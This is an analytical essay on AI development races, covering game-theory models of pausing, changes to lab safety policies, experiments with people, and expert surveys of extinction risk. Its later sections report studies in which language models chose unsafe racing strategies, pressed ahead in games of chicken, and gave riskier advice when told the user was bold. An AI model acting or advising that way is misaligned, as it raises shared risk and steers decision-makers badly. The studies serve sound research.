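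In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), Anthropic explained that it was founded because AI might matter as much as the industrial and scientific revolutions, "but we aren't confident it will go well". In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic no longer promises to pause dangerous AI development regardless of what its rivals do. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's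 *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

A reasons this way in the example, putting the risk at 20 per cent for the company's own system and 40 per cent for a rival's. The argument depends on three estimates: how much safer the company is than its rivals, how much its entry speeds them up, and how likely it is to stay careful once it is ahead.

### Does entry speed everyone up?

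Andy Matuschak, an independent researcher, found Anthropic's case unpersuasive. In his notes, *Anthropic*, he objected that the company had not discussed how its actions would affect other labs, or the incentives that push its founders, funders and staff towards acceleration. In a forum discussion of the same statement, *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, one commenter thought OpenAI and Anthropic, "the two ostensibly safety-minded orgs", were speeding up progress by racing each other.

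The companies can reply that others would build the technology anyway, so one more careful developer speeds up the race only a little. In the example, that developer would have to add 10 points to everyone's risk before it did harm. Nobody has measured how much risk an extra developer actually adds, so neither side can settle the question.

But the reply gets weaker with each careful developer that enters. If B alone carries a 40 per cent risk, the first careful rival, at 20 per cent, lowers the average risk by 10 points. A second lowers it by only 3.3 more, and a third by 1.7. If each entrant also adds 4 points by making everyone hurry, the first still reduces the total risk, but the second increases it. A company that used this argument to join a race that already had a careful developer would need better evidence than the first careful developer did.

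### Everyone thinks they are the careful one

If five developers each believe they are the safest, at least four are wrong. Anthropic acknowledges part of the problem in its 2026 policy, writing that developers may have very different views of good risk assessment.

Suppose A and B each put their own risk at 20 per cent and the other's at 40. Neither wants to race alone, so a mutual pause is still an equilibrium. But each now loses 15.2 by holding back while the other races, compared with 5.6 if it thought the other equally careful. To pause, each therefore needs to be 56 per cent confident that the other will too, up from 32 per cent. Two developers who each think they are the more careful one can end up racing when two who thought each other equally careful would have paused.

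A company could answer this objection by letting outsiders judge. Anthropic says it will publish reports on the risks of its models and seek independent reviews of them. It thinks its industry-wide recommendations would work best if third parties decided which developers had to argue that their systems were safe, and whether those arguments were good enough. But a reviewer who sees only one company's reports cannot tell whether that company is safer than its rivals. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to judge how strong its competitors' protections are.

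### Will a leader spend its lead on safety?

A careful developer that gets ahead may stop being careful. Euronews (2026) reported in April that OpenAI's new principles omitted the promise to step aside. Sam Altman, its chief executive, had recently written that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that "makes people do crazy things". He proposed sharing the technology broadly so that nobody has the ring, which is hard to reconcile with trusting a careful leader.

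The Fletcher School's *Does AI Serve Society or Shareholders* traces a similar change in OpenAI's tax filings. The filing for 2022 described the company's mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity", free of any need to make a financial return. The filing for 2024 left out the word "safely". Wording is weak evidence about conduct, but OpenAI's founding mission was supposed to set it apart from other developers.

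Anthropic's critics make the same complaint. The forum post *What could be more topical on the EAF* accuses the company's leaders of repeatedly giving early investors and staff the impression that it would not push the frontier of capability, before it released models it described as advancing that frontier. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz criticised the company for abandoning many earlier commitments on the ground that competition made them pointless.

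Anthropic still promises to delay development while it believes it has a significant lead, if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match its most capable systems. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, also lists protections the company has promised to keep whatever its rivals do, including safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. But the promise to delay lapses when a rival gets close, which is when hurrying is most tempting.

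A lead may also be too short to use for safety work. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 to 2 per cent in thirteen months. A small gap on tests doesn't prove that a rival could quickly catch up in everything that matters, but it gives a government less reason to count on a long lead.

If hurry makes A less careful in the example, so that its own risk rises from 20 to 35 per cent while B's stays at 40, A's entry makes catastrophe only 2.5 points less likely, instead of 10. A still gains about 7 by racing, and it would gain something until its own risk reached nearly 48 per cent, well above B's. A developer's decision to race is therefore no evidence that it is more careful than its rivals.

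In Aschenbrenner's version of the argument, the United States is the careful leader. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the current American government would use a lead to make the technology safe.

### The least worried developer sets the pace

Even if nobody were biased, the developer that raced first would tend to be one that underestimated the risk. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this the unilateralist's curse. It arises when any one of several people can take a step that affects all of them. If their estimates of the danger differ, the person with the lowest estimate determines whether the step is taken, so the more people who could take it, the more likely somebody is to take it by mistake. Rendall and colleagues apply the idea to superintelligence, and add that even people trying to act responsibly will probably disagree about what is safe.

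Suppose the true risk is 15 per cent, and each developer's estimate is equally likely to fall anywhere between 5 and 25 per cent, so the estimates are right on average. With the running example's payoffs, a developer races whatever its rivals do if its estimate is below 9.1 per cent.

| Developers able to race | Lowest estimate, on average | Chance that at least one races regardless |
|---|---|---|
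| 1 | 15% | 20% |
| 2 | 11.7% | 37% |
| 5 | 8.3% | 68% |
| 10 | 6.8% | 90% |

In the simple pause model, one such developer is enough to start a general race, because once the others know that developer won't stop, they do better by racing too. Five developers who on average think the risk is 15 per cent will therefore probably race.

The relevant number is how many developers could reach the frontier. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Most had little chance of building superintelligence, but cheaper computing or better methods would let more of them try.

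Developers' estimates also come partly from the same published research, so their errors are less independent than assumed in the table. If they all made the same error, adding developers wouldn't matter, but they could all be wrong at once.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suggested that people in this position should give weight to the group's judgement. Suppose a developer's estimate is 6 per cent and four equally well-informed rivals average 17. The average of all five is 14.8, so the developer should suspect that it has missed something. But their argument concerns people who share the same aims, who would each want to hold back once they accepted that they were probably mistaken. A developer in a race might accept that it is probably mistaken and still go ahead, because it expects somebody else to.

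### Why rivals' estimates don't converge

In theory, honest rivals should not be able to disagree for long. In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that if two people start with the same probabilities and update them correctly on different evidence, their estimates must be equal once those estimates are common knowledge, meaning that each knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows this, and so on. This is true even if they don't show each other their evidence.

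For example, suppose the risk of catastrophe is 50 per cent if alignment is hard and zero if it is easy. Both developers initially believe there is a 20 per cent chance that it is hard. Each runs a private test that gives a bad result 75 per cent of the time if alignment is hard and 25 per cent of the time if it is easy.

A gets a bad result, which triples the odds that alignment is hard. Its probability that alignment is hard rises to 43 per cent and its p to 21 per cent, which puts it in an assurance game. B gets a good result, which divides the odds by three. Its probability falls to 8 per cent and its p to 4 per cent, which puts it in a prisoner's dilemma. If both honestly announce their estimates, each can work out the other's result. The two results cancel, so both return to a 20 per cent probability that alignment is hard and a p of 10 per cent. That is just above the 9.1 per cent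 threshold, so both are now in an assurance game.

Real developers rarely meet these conditions, and they are especially unlikely to share a starting point. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so people's estimates depend heavily on what they thought before they saw any evidence. Rendall and colleagues report that Fearon asks how anyone can usefully define something that, by hypothesis, nobody can yet conceive of. They think he uses this question to discount the danger, and they reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. Neither side is missing a fact that the other could supply. If A starts with a 40 per cent probability that alignment is hard and B with 10 per cent, their values of p are 20 and 5 per cent, and telling each other these figures gives neither a reason to revise its estimate.

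Developers also have evidence that their rivals can't see, because they keep their strongest models and many of their test results private. Aumann's result would still apply if they announced their estimates honestly, but a company that admitted to a high p might frighten investors and invite regulation. Abiri argues that companies and officials use the rhetoric of a race to resist safety rules. He cites OpenAI's 2025 warning to the American government about "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". People who benefit from believing that a risk is low may also persuade themselves that it is.

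### Distrust of a rival's warnings

B learns little from A's warning that alignment is hard, because A would give the same warning whether or not it believed it. If A is truly frightened, it wants B to stop because it gets 0 from a mutual pause and −17.6 from a mutual race. If A privately puts the risk at 5 per cent, it still wants B to stop, because it would then get 4.5 by racing alone instead of −2.15 when both race.

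Suppose B starts with a 10 per cent probability that alignment is hard, and thinks A would issue its warning nine times in ten if alignment is hard and six times in ten if it is easy. The warning then raises B's probability that alignment is hard only to 14 per cent, and B's p from 5 to 7 per cent, which leaves B in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose instead that the warning came from an independent body that B trusted to issue it nine times in ten if alignment is hard but only two times in ten if it is easy. B's p would then rise to 17 per cent, and B would be willing to stop if A did.

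A frontrunner's warnings are especially hard to trust, because a pause would preserve its lead. A Chinese official who had read Aschenbrenner's plan could reasonably suspect that an American warning was meant to advance that plan.

A developer can make its warnings more believable by publishing tests that rivals can repeat on their own systems. The forum post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* gives common knowledge of the risks as one of the original aims of company safety policies. The hope was that tying dangerous capabilities to specific threats would help everyone see whether AI systems were becoming dangerous. A company's report that its own model escaped control is also easier to believe than a warning about another company's model, because the report harms the company that issues it.

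An offer to accept inspection is more convincing than a warning alone, because accepting inspection means giving up the chance to race while a rival pauses. The offer doesn't prove that the developer is very worried, since in the running example anyone with a p above 2.9 per cent prefers a verified mutual pause to a mutual race.

### What they can still agree on

In the earlier example, A puts the risk at 20 per cent and B puts it at 5 per cent, but both prefer a mutual pause to a mutual race. However, B would cheat on a pause if it could get away with it, so the agreement has to remove that temptation without changing B's mind about alignment.

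Verification may be enough to deter B from cheating. Suppose A has some chance of catching B's cheating early enough to race on equal terms. B then gets −2.15 if A catches it and 4.5 if A doesn't, so B does better not to cheat once the chance of being caught is above 68 per cent. The worried side most needs inspections, because B knows that A doesn't want to race alone.

A's threat to resume racing also has to be believable. It is believable here because, if B races, A gains 5.6 by racing too. If A thought that its own entry would make the race much more dangerous, the threat would not be believable, and B could break the pause knowing that A would stand aside.

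Sanctions can make up for weaker inspections. Abraham and colleagues point to research on how rivals can use rewards, punishments and sanctions to promote cooperation in a race. The table shows how much B must lose from sanctions each time A catches it cheating, in addition to what it loses from the renewed race.

| Chance of catching B in time | Penalty needed if B's p is 5% | Penalty needed if B's p is 1% |
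|---|---|---|
| 80% | none | 4.2 |
| 60% | 0.9 | 7.9 |
| 40% | 4.6 | 15.3 |
| 20% | 15.9 | 37.6 |

At 1 per cent, B is in a deadlock and expects a payoff of about 2 from an open race, so it would not sign an agreement that offered it only penalties.

**Side payments**, such as access to advanced chips or a guaranteed share of the profits from AI that is later built safely, could bring it in. If the penalty for cheating is that A stops paying, the payment must be at least as large as the penalty in the table. Assuming that the two sides' payoffs are in the same units, A would give up as much as 17.6 to avoid a mutual race. That is enough to pay a B at 5 per cent if A would catch at least 19 per cent of its cheating, and a B at 1 per cent if A would catch at least 36 per cent. Payments can't replace inspection, since a developer that A never catches can keep the payments and race.

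Another drawback of payments is that if A pays developers that claim to see little risk, a worried developer has a reason to hide its worry. Sanctions avoid this problem and cost A nothing as long as B complies, but A needs some power over B to impose them.

**Joint safety research** doesn't require a pause. Rendall and colleagues think it might succeed even if other initiatives fail, because it would make whoever deploys superintelligence first more likely to know how to align it. If A thinks its help would cut the risk from B's system from 40 to 30 per cent, A gains 4.8 even while both are racing. B might think the help unnecessary but would have little reason to refuse it.

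**A conditional pause** makes use of A and B's disagreement about how hard alignment is. Suppose again that the risk is 50 per cent if alignment is hard and zero if it is easy, and that A puts the chance that it is hard at 40 per cent and B puts it at 10 per cent. They agree to run a test together before either races further. The test gives a bad result 80 per cent of the time if alignment is hard and 5 per cent of the time if it is easy. If the result is bad, both pause, and otherwise both race.

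B thinks a bad result has only a 12.5 per cent chance, so it expects to give up little by making the promise. But a bad result would raise B's p to 32 per cent, and B would then want to pause as long as A paused too. A thinks the chance of a bad result is 35 per cent, and a good one would lower its p to 6 per cent. By their own estimates, the agreement is worth about 1.6 to B and −2.2 to A, while racing is worth −2.15 to B and −17.6 to A. B also prefers the agreement to an unconditional pause, which is worth 0.

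The developers have to agree on the test before either knows the result. That may be the hardest part, since Anthropic writes in its 2026 policy that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a system has become dangerous.

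## Experiments with people and language models

The models assume that players calculate their expected payoffs and hold back once the risk is high enough. Researchers can test parts of this assumption by paying people to play simplified races with different levels of risk. The stakes are far lower than in the real race, but an experiment can show whether people take more care when disaster is more likely, and whether they manage to stop together when stopping would benefit them all.

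### A race for two pounds

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited volunteers online to play companies competing in pairs for "technological supremacy". In every round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half steps. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, on top of small payments for each round.

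Unsafe choices also raised the risk of a setback that would wipe out everything the player had earned in the race. A player who always chose Unsafe faced the maximum risk, which the organisers set at 10, 60 or 90 per cent for different pairs, and one who chose Unsafe half the time faced half that risk. Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback.

If each player must be either safe throughout or unsafe throughout, the only equilibrium when the maximum risk is below 51.5 per cent is for both to be unsafe. Between 51.5 and 92.1 per cent, both being safe is also an equilibrium, as in an assurance game. Above 92.1 per cent, it is the only equilibrium. If players can also copy each other's last move, Fernández Domingos and Han's model predicts that almost all choices will be unsafe when the maximum risk is 10 or 60 per cent, and almost none when it is 90 per cent.

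The volunteers' choices changed much less with risk than that. On average they chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, and 56 per cent of the time when it was 60 or 90 per cent. At 90 per cent, a winner who chose Unsafe that often had about an even chance of losing everything.

Fernández Domingos and Han published two predictions before collecting any data. They expected more Safe choices at 90 per cent than at 60, and they expected people who chose riskier gambles in a separate task to differ from others in how often they chose Unsafe. The data supported neither prediction. Of the 471 people they recruited, 340 finished, and the main regressions use 2,888 decisions by 338 players.

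The researchers added the 10 per cent setting later, after seeing that people were not behaving as their model predicted. Players chose Unsafe more often there than at the two higher settings, but the researchers ran the settings at different times with different mixes of people. South Africans made up 69 per cent of the players in the 10 per cent setting and 23 per cent in the 60 per cent setting. The difference was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

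The model can match the volunteers' choices if it includes enough noise. In the version that fits best, a player comparing two strategies whose payoffs differ by 50 units, half the prize, adopts the better one only 62 per cent of the time. The fit is therefore weak evidence that payoffs were driving people's choices.

### Copying a rival and falling behind

In analyses that Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned in advance, the best predictor of an Unsafe choice was the rival's previous move. If the rival had just chosen Unsafe, a player's odds of doing the same were about 2.4 times as high, enough to raise a 50 per cent chance to about 70. In their preregistered analysis, this effect was weaker and narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance.

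Players who fell behind also chose Unsafe more often, which fits the theory that laggards are harder to restrain than leaders. But the evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The effect is clear only after a round in which both players chose Safe, when being a step behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third. That result is barely significant, and it loses significance if the regression leaves out the player's first-round choice. After a player's own Unsafe choice, being behind was associated with slightly fewer Unsafe choices.

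The regressions explain only a small part of the variation in people's choices, and they cannot prove that one move caused the next. Still, the finding is plausible because people often copy a rival's last move in other repeated games. It suggests that a developer's carelessness or restraint might lead its rivals to act the same way.

The risk in the experiment was private, whereas most of the race models are about shared risk. A player worried about the setback could avoid it altogether by losing, and at the 90 per cent setting the model's best strategy against an unsafe rival is to do so by staying half a step behind. People might match a reckless rival even more readily in a race where a disaster would ruin everyone, because holding back would not protect them.

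### Losing everything together

Climate researchers have run experiments in which a whole group risks losing money if it misses a shared target. The best known, *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008), put people in groups of six and gave each person €40. In each of ten rounds, everyone could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund, knowing what the others had given in earlier rounds. If the fund reached €120, everyone kept the money they had left. Otherwise, they all lost it with a probability of 10, 50 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

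A fair share was €20, which left each person with €20. If nobody gave anything, each person would expect to keep €36 when the probability of loss was 10 per cent, €20 when it was 50 per cent, and €4 when it was 90 per cent. So at 10 per cent the game is like a deadlock, where the group does better by ignoring the danger. At 90 per cent it is an assurance game, where each player wants to give €20 if the others do, and nothing if the others give nothing.

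Groups generally failed to reach the target at the two lower settings. At 90 per cent, half of them succeeded and the rest narrowly missed. A narrow miss is about the worst result, since the players have paid nearly the full cost and will probably still lose the rest of their money. In *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, a later team reran the 90 per cent setting as a baseline for studying groups with unequal wealth.

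These results fit the simple models better than the results of the race for £2 did. A higher chance of shared ruin made people more willing to hold back, and mutual restraint became possible where the theory predicts it. But half the groups still failed at a risk of 90 per cent, even though everybody knew the risk and the target and had ten rounds to reach it.

The players in that experiment could signal their intentions only through their contributions. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* reports that groups did better when players could also tell each other how they felt and what they expected. Communication did not change the behaviour of committed free riders, but it helped the more cooperative players keep contributing when the group was behind.

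### When nobody knows where the danger starts

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested whether it matters what people are uncertain about. They ran 40 groups of ten students at the University of Magdeburg. Each student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten at €1 each for the group. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member, including the buyer. If the group bought fewer than a certain number of chips, each member lost a further sum. The students also had €20 that they could not spend on chips, so that nobody would lose money overall.

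In the simplest version, everybody knew that the group needed 150 chips and that each member would lose €15 if it fell short. In a second version, the loss could be anything from €10 to €20. In a third, the number of chips needed could be anything from 100 to 200, and in a fourth both were uncertain. A computerised spinning wheel set the unknown amounts after the students had paid. Before buying, each student proposed a group target and pledged a contribution, but neither was binding.

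| What the students knew in advance | Groups that avoided the loss | Chips pledged, average group | Chips bought, average group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips needed and size of loss | 8 of 10 | 147 | 151 |
| Chips needed only | 10 of 10 | 144 | 156 |
| Size of loss only | 0 of 10 | 158 | 77 |
| Neither | 0 of 10 | 155 | 80 |

Groups did far worse when they were uncertain at what point the disaster would start, but not when they were uncertain how bad it would be. The groups uncertain about the starting point pledged slightly more than the others, but at least three-quarters of their students bought fewer chips than they had promised.

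The prices of the chips explain why. Suppose the group needs exactly 150 chips and the other nine students have bought 15 each. The tenth can buy ten cheap chips and five expensive ones for €6, which returns €0.75 and saves the student from losing €15. Nobody has to enforce this agreement, because a student who breaks it loses money.

If the number needed is instead equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200, each chip after the group's first 100 cuts the chance of disaster by one percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to each member, or €0.20 with the €0.05 payment. An expensive chip therefore costs its buyer €1 and is worth €0.20 to the buyer, but €2 to the group. Everyone would be better off if everyone bought these chips, but each student is better off leaving it to the others. This makes the game a ten-player prisoner's dilemma, whereas with a known danger point it was an assurance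 game.

Barrett's *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* gives the theory behind this result. The threat of a catastrophe can hold a treaty together when everyone knows where the catastrophe begins and avoiding it is well worth the cost. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, found that cooperation survives a little uncertainty about the danger point but collapses when there is more. With the prices used in 2012, cooperation should collapse when the uncertain range is about 16 chips wide, because a chip then saves its buyer roughly what it costs. According to *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, groups that face an uncertain danger point still contribute more than groups that face none.

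### What the climate games imply about AI

For AI, the danger point would be the level of capability at which developers can no longer control their systems, and experts disagree about where it is. Suppose each step forward is worth 1 to the developer that takes it, and each of two developers loses 100 in a catastrophe. If both know that the 50th step brings catastrophe, neither will take it. If it is equally likely to be any of the next 150 steps, the next one carries a risk of 1 in 150, which is an expected loss of about 0.67 for each developer. The developer that takes the step gains about 0.33 on average, while the two together lose about 0.33. Each therefore has a reason to keep going even though they agree that some step will bring catastrophe.

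On this view, arguing about whether a loss of control would kill everyone or merely be terrible does little for cooperation, and evidence about when control would fail could do much more. But this holds only for people who already think the loss would be large. Every student in Magdeburg knew the loss would be at least €10, nearly twice the net cost of a fair share, whereas some AI developers may doubt there will be any loss at all.

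The comparison between climate games and AI development has other weaknesses. Climate contributions add up, so one country's extra effort can make up for another's neglect, but extra care by some AI developers may not help if another can cross the danger point alone. The climate games also have no prize for being ahead, unlike the AI race. On the other hand, only a few developers are near the frontier, and a few should find it easier to agree than ten. Developers can also learn about the danger as they go, so the uncertain range might shrink before anyone reaches it.

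### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models, the systems behind AI chatbots, play the race for £2 against copies of themselves. They kept the same rules and three levels of risk, and compared the results with those of the human volunteers. Fernández Domingos and Han both worked on the study.

Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time. GPT-5-nano did so 17 per cent of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22 per cent, Claude Opus 5 33 per cent and GPT-5.4-nano 54 per cent. Google's three Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 per cent. The table shows how often each player chose Unsafe at each maximum risk, where Pham and colleagues report it. The human figures leave out the first round.

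| Player | 10% risk | 60% risk | 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretical prediction | 99% | 98% | 2% |
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

The Gemini models chose Unsafe less often as the risk rose, while the two GPT models' choices hardly changed. Claude Opus 5's choices changed the most, from Unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk to almost never at the highest.

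People also varied much more than any one model did. Pham and colleagues found eleven common patterns in the players' first five rounds, and people used all of them. The Claude Opus 5 players all fell into two of these patterns, both starting with a round in which both sides chose Safe. GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average but rarely reacted to its rival's previous move, which was the best predictor of people's choices. Claude Sonnet 5 reacted to its rival much as people did but chose Unsafe far less often.

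Pham and colleagues also ran races among three, four and five copies of the two GPT models. In several formal models, extra competitors make a race more dangerous. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16, 27 and 22 per cent of the time with three, four and five players, and GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 84 and 87 per cent. The number of players had no steady effect on either, but the payoffs changed with it too, so this is a poor test of that prediction.

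The models may not always have understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this directly on only one model, the small Qwen2.5-7B, which was not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22 per cent. When they retold the game with different stories and used the letters P and Q for the two choices, the model's behaviour changed by as much as 34 percentage points.

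### Advice from a model

*GT-HarmBench* gave 15 models 1,535 written scenarios, such as a defence minister's decision about autonomous weapons, and asked each model to choose separately for each side. The models picked the action that was best for the two sides together 61 per cent of the time. The figure was 47 per cent in prisoner's dilemmas, 57 per cent in assurance games and 77 per cent in games of chicken.

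Cooperation varied widely between models. In prisoner's dilemmas, Claude 4.5 Opus cooperated 98 per cent of the time and Grok 4.1 Fast 2 per cent. Some models also cooperated more in prisoner's dilemmas than in assurance games, even though the incentives favour cooperation more in assurance games. GPT-5.2, for example, cooperated 59 per cent of the time in prisoner's dilemmas and 31 per cent in assurance games. These models may have responded more to how the stories sounded than to the payoffs.

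The wording also mattered a lot. When the scenarios also gave the payoffs as numbers, models chose the best joint outcome less often in prisoner's dilemmas and games of chicken. When the researchers reduced the prisoner's dilemmas to numbers alone, the models raced, or did the equivalent, about 91 per cent of the time.

*GT-HarmBench* compares models with one another, so it doesn't show whether people would have chosen better. Neither study shows much about today's race, because people run the companies and governments involved. Both are more relevant to the advice those people might get from AI systems. A minister who asked two models whether to sign a treaty could get opposite answers, and might get a more selfish answer by adding a payoff table to the question.

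Pham and colleagues added a sentence to the models' instructions describing how willing the company's executive was to take risks. Moving from the most cautious description to the boldest raised the share of Unsafe choices by 51 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. The human volunteers' attitudes to risk had almost no connection with how they played. A model might therefore advise a leader who describes himself as bold to take more risk than he would have taken on his own.

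Models could also be useful as go-betweens. *GT-HarmBench* tested several ways of changing the scenarios, and the most effective was to add a trusted mediator who privately recommended an action to each side, which raised the share of choices that were best for both sides by 31 percentage points. But when the sides could exchange messages in games of chicken, models told that the other side would give way often pressed ahead, and the share of games that ended in a crash rose from 6 to 26 per cent. Binding contracts raised it to 38 per cent.

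### Small stakes and ordinary volunteers

In role-play simulations, participants act as companies or governments over several imagined years, and organisers decide the results of their choices. Gruetzemacher and colleagues drew lessons from such exercises in *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (2025), which Fernández Domingos and Han cite. Players can bargain, bluff and come up with moves that a two-choice game leaves out, so simulations can reveal possibilities that theorists have missed. They are a poor way to measure how often races end badly, because the organisers decide how dangerous the technology is and the players know that nothing real is at stake.

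Laboratory races have real but small stakes, and the ratio of possible loss to possible gain matters more than the amounts. In the race for £2, a setback can't cost a player more than the player has earned in the race. Two safe players expect 59 units each. Against a safe rival, a player who is always unsafe can expect about 63 units more than that if there is no setback, and to lose the 59 if there is one. Disaster is therefore about as bad as winning is good, so the threshold for mutual safety is close to 50 per cent. In the running example, where disaster is ten times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 9.1 per cent. An organiser could test a threshold that low by giving each player £20 to put at risk in a race for £2. Even then, nobody would be risking anything like their own death or their country's defeat.

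The participants also differ from the people who make decisions about AI. The volunteers in the race experiment had an average age of 28, and the Magdeburg groups were made up of students. They played as individuals, with no board, investors or voters to answer to. Chief executives and heads of government reached their positions partly by competing, and might be keener to win than students. They also have advisers and more than two minutes to make each decision.

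Time is another difference. Most of these games last less than an hour, although *Co-evolution of behaviour and beliefs in social dilemmas* describes groups of six in Spain that faced a shared risk once a day for 28 days. This gave people time to form expectations of one another, but a group that failed one day lost only that day's points and could try again the next.

The effect of framing is harder to judge. The race experiment told people that they were competing for supremacy and called the choices SAFE and UNSAFE, which may have pushed them toward both choices. The Magdeburg students did not know that their game was about the climate. Because the four versions of that game differed only in what the students knew, wording can't explain why an uncertain danger point did so much damage. This makes the comparison much more trustworthy than any single percentage from these experiments. Laboratory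 experiments can't establish how high p must be before a government would stop.

In all these games, the organisers also told every player the same odds, so players could doubt each other's intentions but had no reason to think that others estimated the risk differently. The experiments therefore don't test how a worried developer that puts p at 20 per cent might race because its rival puts it at 5 per cent.

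## What experts, developers and governments say the risk is

Players in the laboratory games knew the odds of disaster, but nobody knows them for superintelligence, so researchers have to ask people for estimates. Many published estimates are close to one of the running example's two thresholds, 2.9 and 9.1 per cent, so the wording of a question can change which game a person appears to be playing.

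### AI researchers

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press account of the latest survey, the group invited 19,874 people in December 2024 who had published at leading AI venues the year before. It received 2,052 replies, analysed 1,580 of them and released the results in September 2026.

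The main question was how likely it was that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10 per cent and the mean was 18.3 per cent. Richard Hanania reports in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of respondents said 1 per cent or less, and a quarter said 25 per cent or more.

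The median estimate rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to 10 per cent in 2024, while the mean rose only from 16.2 to 18.3 per cent. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5 to 10 when a few change their minds. Across all versions of the question in 2024, 51 per cent of researchers gave at least 10 per cent, so the median only just reached that figure.

Roussel and colleagues took most of the evidence for their 15 per cent figure from the 2023 round of the survey. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, gave different versions of the question to different groups of researchers.

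| What researchers estimated in 2023 | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or permanent disempowerment caused by future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| The same, caused by people's inability to control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Extremely bad long-run effects, assuming machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |

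These answers are inconsistent. Extinction through loss of control of AI can't be more likely than extinction from AI by any route, yet researchers asked about loss of control gave higher figures. For the last question, researchers had to assume that very capable machines would exist, which should have raised their estimates, but the mean was the lowest. They also had to divide 100 per cent among outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad, which may have reminded them of the good ones. A change of wording was therefore enough to move the median estimate from 5 per cent, where the race is a prisoner's dilemma, to 10 per cent, where it is an assurance game.

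Wording can matter far more than this. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude, depending on whether they were first shown the odds of rare events. AI researchers' estimates would probably change less, because they are more used to numbers and those who had thought more about the risks tended to give higher estimates.

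Grace and colleagues also asked about alignment, summarising the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". Of those who answered, 57 per cent thought this problem harder or much harder than other problems in AI, and 54 per cent thought it very important or among the field's most important. Most did not think it more valuable to work on now than other problems. "Harder than other problems" could mean two extra weeks of work or twenty extra years, and the race models require an estimate of that extra time.

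### Worried researchers who don't want to slow down

More than half of the researchers in the 2024 survey put the risk at 10 per cent or more, which in the running example is high enough to make a mutual pause preferable to a mutual race. But Portfolio reports that when AI Impacts asked what global pace of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34 per cent chose a faster pace, 29 per cent the current one and 34 per cent a slower one. Support for a "much slower" pace rose from 5 to 9 per cent in a year.

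Fear of cheating can't explain this, because in the 2023 wording the researchers were told to assume that any change would affect all projects equally. Many researchers may expect AI to do enormous good, which would make their W larger than 10. In 2023, 68 per cent of them thought good outcomes from very capable machines were more likely than bad ones, although nearly half of these optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 per cent chance. Others may doubt that a slower pace would make anyone safer. Either way, a researcher's estimate of the danger is a poor predictor of whether they want restraint.

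The low response rate is another reason to treat the results with caution. About 10 per cent of those invited replied in 2024, and 15 per cent in 2023, which Grace and colleagues consider normal for a large survey of experts. Katja Grace, who has led all four rounds, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have made people underrate the method. The invitation list is a bigger problem, because frontier companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts drew it. Their staff, who see the strongest systems first, are therefore probably underrepresented.

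Some people may also answer a direct question about extinction without otherwise thinking about it much. A separate study, mentioned in Portfolio, asked more than 4,000 AI researchers to name their main concern in their own words, and only 3 per cent named existential risk. A person can give extinction a 10 per cent chance on a survey and still worry more about something else.

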